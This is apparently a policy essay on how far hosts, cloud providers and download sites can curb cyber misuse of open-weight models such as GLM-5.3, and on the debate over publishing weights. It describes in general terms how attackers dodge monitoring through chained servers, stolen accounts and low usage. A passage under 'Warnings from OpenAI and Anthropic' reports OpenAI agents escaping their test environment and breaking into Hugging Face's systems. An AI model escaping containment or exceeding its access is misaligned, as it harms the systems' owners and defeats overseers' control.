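| Business | What it can normally see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Site that offers weights for download | The account, if it requires one | Verify identity, remove copies altered for attacks |
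| Cloud company that rents out chips | The customer, the payment, the number of chips, and the volume and destination of traffic | Verify identity, investigate complaints, close accounts |
| Company that runs open-weight models for others | All of this, and the text of every request | Filter requests, look for patterns of misuse, ban customers |

A company that runs GLM-5.3 for its customers could apply much the same controls as OpenAI or Anthropic, such as running a classifier on every request and requiring proof of identity before allowing exploit development. Epoch's experience suggests these controls are weak or absent, since no provider refused or blocked its work on Firefox. Providers have little reason to be strict, because filters cost money and annoy legitimate customers, who can easily move to a competitor running the same model. Attackers can move too, so filters would have little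 effect unless they were common among providers.

A cloud company that rents out chips usually does not monitor what its customers do with them. Banks and hospitals rent computers partly because the company promises not to look. The company can still notice a rented server scanning thousands of machines on the internet. But an attacker can develop exploits on that server and then launch the attack through a chain of other servers, as the Equifax intruders did.

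Download sites have the least control. Hugging Face, the best-known one, can require an account or remove a file, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. The licence that Z.AI used for GLM-5.2 expressly permits this.

### Identity rules

The United States has come close to requiring cloud companies to identify customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American providers to check the identity of foreigners who rent their computers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also called for providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models that could help with cyberattacks. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both. It would have required providers and their foreign resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses.

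Biden left office without a final rule. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which was the legal basis for the reporting duty, but kept his own 2021 order, which is the legal basis for identity checks. Many providers check customers anyway, mainly to prevent fraud. Large providers also often require new customers to ask before renting many advanced chips. China has required real names for many online services since 2017, and its main cloud companies ask for identity documents.

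American export rules also restrict who can buy the most advanced chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend these controls to foreigners who use such chips through the cloud. Chip controls mainly target model training. They could lengthen the gap between open-weight and hosted models by slowing Chinese developers, but they would do little to stop an attacker from running weights that are already public. The controls may also fail to block access to the chips. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of having access to GB300s, Nvidia chips covered by the controls.

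### How little computing an attack needs

The 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, enough to train one of the largest models. An attack needs far less. A model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses, for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters per token, so an attempt with 200 million tokens, the limit in AISI's December tests, takes at most about

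2 × 40 billion × 200 million = 1.6 × 10^19 operations

The threshold is about six million times higher. No rule designed to notice the training of a large model could notice this attempt.

The bill would not stand out either. At the illustrative price of $24 an hour for an eight-chip server, the $42 AISI reported for a successful attack would pay for less than two hours, and the $1,000 Epoch spent on each version of Firefox would pay for about 42 hours. Many small companies rent more than that to run programming assistants. Programming agents also reread files and run tests for hours, much as an agent developing an exploit does, so a provider that sees only how busy the chips are could hardly tell the two apart.

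Larger operations leave more evidence for investigators. A group that targets hundreds of victims has to pay for computing every month, and its failed attempts add to the bill. If investigators seize one of its machines, payment and identity records could lead them to the people who rented it. Identity checks are therefore probably more useful for catching attackers than for stopping a first attack. They could also deter people who live where the police would act on the records, but they are less of a deterrent to a gang protected by its government.

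Companies that run models for others can see the text, which reveals much more than the amount of computing does. They would still have to distinguish an attacker from a professional tester, as developers of hosted models do. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, an open letter from August 2026, asks AI companies to make agents' identities "traceable and accountable". This could help a website decide which agents to trust. An attacker running a downloaded model would leave the identification out, so it would help only if websites treated unidentified agents with more suspicion.

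### Private, foreign and stolen computers

An attacker who owns the hardware avoids all these checks. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which fill about 377 gigabytes at half a byte each. It fits on the Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, though it would run slowly. Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to run secretly at home. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class, so it needs roughly 1,500 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. That is more than a server with eight H200 chips can hold, so a small gang would probably have to rent hardware.

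That protection may not last, because developers often fit similar abilities into smaller models later. Z.AI has already published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters and would need only about 160 gigabytes when compressed. Separate tests would be needed to show how much of the larger model's hacking skill it keeps.

The rule proposed in 2024 would have applied to American cloud companies and their foreign resellers, so an attacker could also have avoided it by renting from an unrelated company abroad. Criminals already use "bulletproof" hosts, which advertise that they ignore complaints and police requests. The US Treasury sanctioned two Russian ones, Zservers and Aeza Group, in 2025. Sanctions cut such companies off from American banks and suppliers but do not shut down their servers. If such a host bought suitable chips, it could offer open-weight models too.

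Stolen accounts also defeat identity checks, because the records identify the victim instead of the thief. In 2024 the security company Sysdig reported that attackers had used stolen cloud credentials to run hosted models. It estimated that this could cost one victim more than $46,000 a day. A bill that large attracts attention, but a large company might not notice one of $42 or even $1,000, so spending limits and alerts would catch thieves less often if they kept their use low.

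### Warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic

Because control after release is so weak, the dispute is mostly about whether developers should publish such weights at all. On 17 August 2026, three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that OpenAI had started giving its cyber abilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published weights for models only a few months behind. He warned that the next such model, due at the end of August, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out that the passage links to GLM-5.3 without naming it.

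A few weeks before Brockman made his argument, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, using previously unknown flaws and leaked passwords. The break-in supports his view that companies have serious flaws to repair, but it is weaker support for restricting open weights, because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

Anthropic objects specifically to GLM-5.3's lax safeguards. Fasano and colleagues conclude that these significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders benefit too. The model's cyber abilities and weak safeguards are more dangerous together than either would be alone. Anthropic can close the account of someone who abuses its models, but nobody can withdraw weights that have already been downloaded. AISI described the growing cyber abilities of open models as "a persistent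 and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

Both companies sell hosted models and lose customers to open-weight competitors. Their opponents have commercial interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them.

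### The case for publishing

Z.AI defended its release as an "open shield", reasoning that wide access helps defenders protect themselves. GLM-5.3 is also much cheaper per token than Mythos Preview. Z.AI charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Once their credits ran out, Project Glasswing's members paid about 18 times as much for input to Mythos Preview and 28 times as much for output. The models may need different numbers of tokens for the same task, but a school or a small water company could more easily afford GLM-5.3.

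Open weights also protect privacy, since a defender can safely show a local model passwords, unpublished flaws and records of a break-in. Vonk adds that nobody can take a local model away, change it or raise its price. Customers can lose access to a hosted model, as they did when the American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A European hospital that depended on either model would have lost it for weeks, for reasons unrelated to the hospital. Open weights also help maintainers and researchers who cannot pass vetting by the developer of a hosted model.

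Hugging Face, which supports open models, was the victim of an AI attack. Axios reports that the company used GLM-5.2 for defence. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), replied to Brockman on 20 August, agreeing that defenders needed much more help but saying he wanted them to have both hosted and open-weight models. He thought the real danger was that attackers and defenders had unequal abilities and resources.

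Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. That benefit is hard to weigh against a number of break-ins, so people who agree on all the evidence about exploits could still disagree about whether to publish a model's weights.

The argument that published weights help defenders is sound for organisations with someone to run the model and install the fixes. It is weaker for organisations without such staff, which are also the easiest targets. An attacker can use new weights within days, while a typical company takes months to install a fix. Easy access may therefore help attackers before it helps defenders, who benefit most in the long run.

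### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that people who expected open-weight models to cripple the internet had made a falsifiable prediction and looked likely to be wrong. He thought that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks, but that this would have looked like an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the kind of risk.

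On 30 October, after Black October's disclosures, Lambert reviewed earlier predictions. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Lambert still found much of this language exaggerated, but he no longer thought "fine" described what was coming. He now expected the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. He also gave more credit to people who had described a new period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He still believed that open models help balance attack and defence.

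The reassessment leaves a gap in his argument. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and other Glasswing members had spent months searching their own products. A quiet September would therefore show what happens when weights are published after defenders have had a head start. Wiblin's warning was about April, when they would have had none. The opposing predictions use the words "severe" and "disaster", which have no agreed size, so it is hard to say what number of attacks would prove them wrong.

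### What one developer or government could achieve

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 68 days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. If Z.AI had never published them, attackers would have had to wait those 68 days for a model at least as good at attacking simulated networks, and perhaps longer for one as good at building exploits. That delay would have had some value, particularly if defenders knew about it and used it. But Z.AI alone would have lost users and reputation by holding back, and its competitor would have gained.

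The American government has little power over such a decision. Its export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can already obtain, and the weights in question are Chinese. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the strongest closed models, but it exempted open ones, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule. Banning Americans from using Chinese weights would mostly deprive law-abiding defenders of them. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since August 2025 it has obliged developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, even when they publish the weights, but European attackers would still be able to get copies from elsewhere.

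Uren, writing in Lawfare, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That is probably true in the long run, but delay may still be possible. AISI treats the gap between hosted and open-weight models as advance notice of when abilities will become available without a host's protections, and governments can use that notice even if nobody extends it. Extending it by more than a couple of months would require Z.AI, Moonshot and the few other developers at their level to hold back together. The Chinese government has far more influence than the American one over whether they do.
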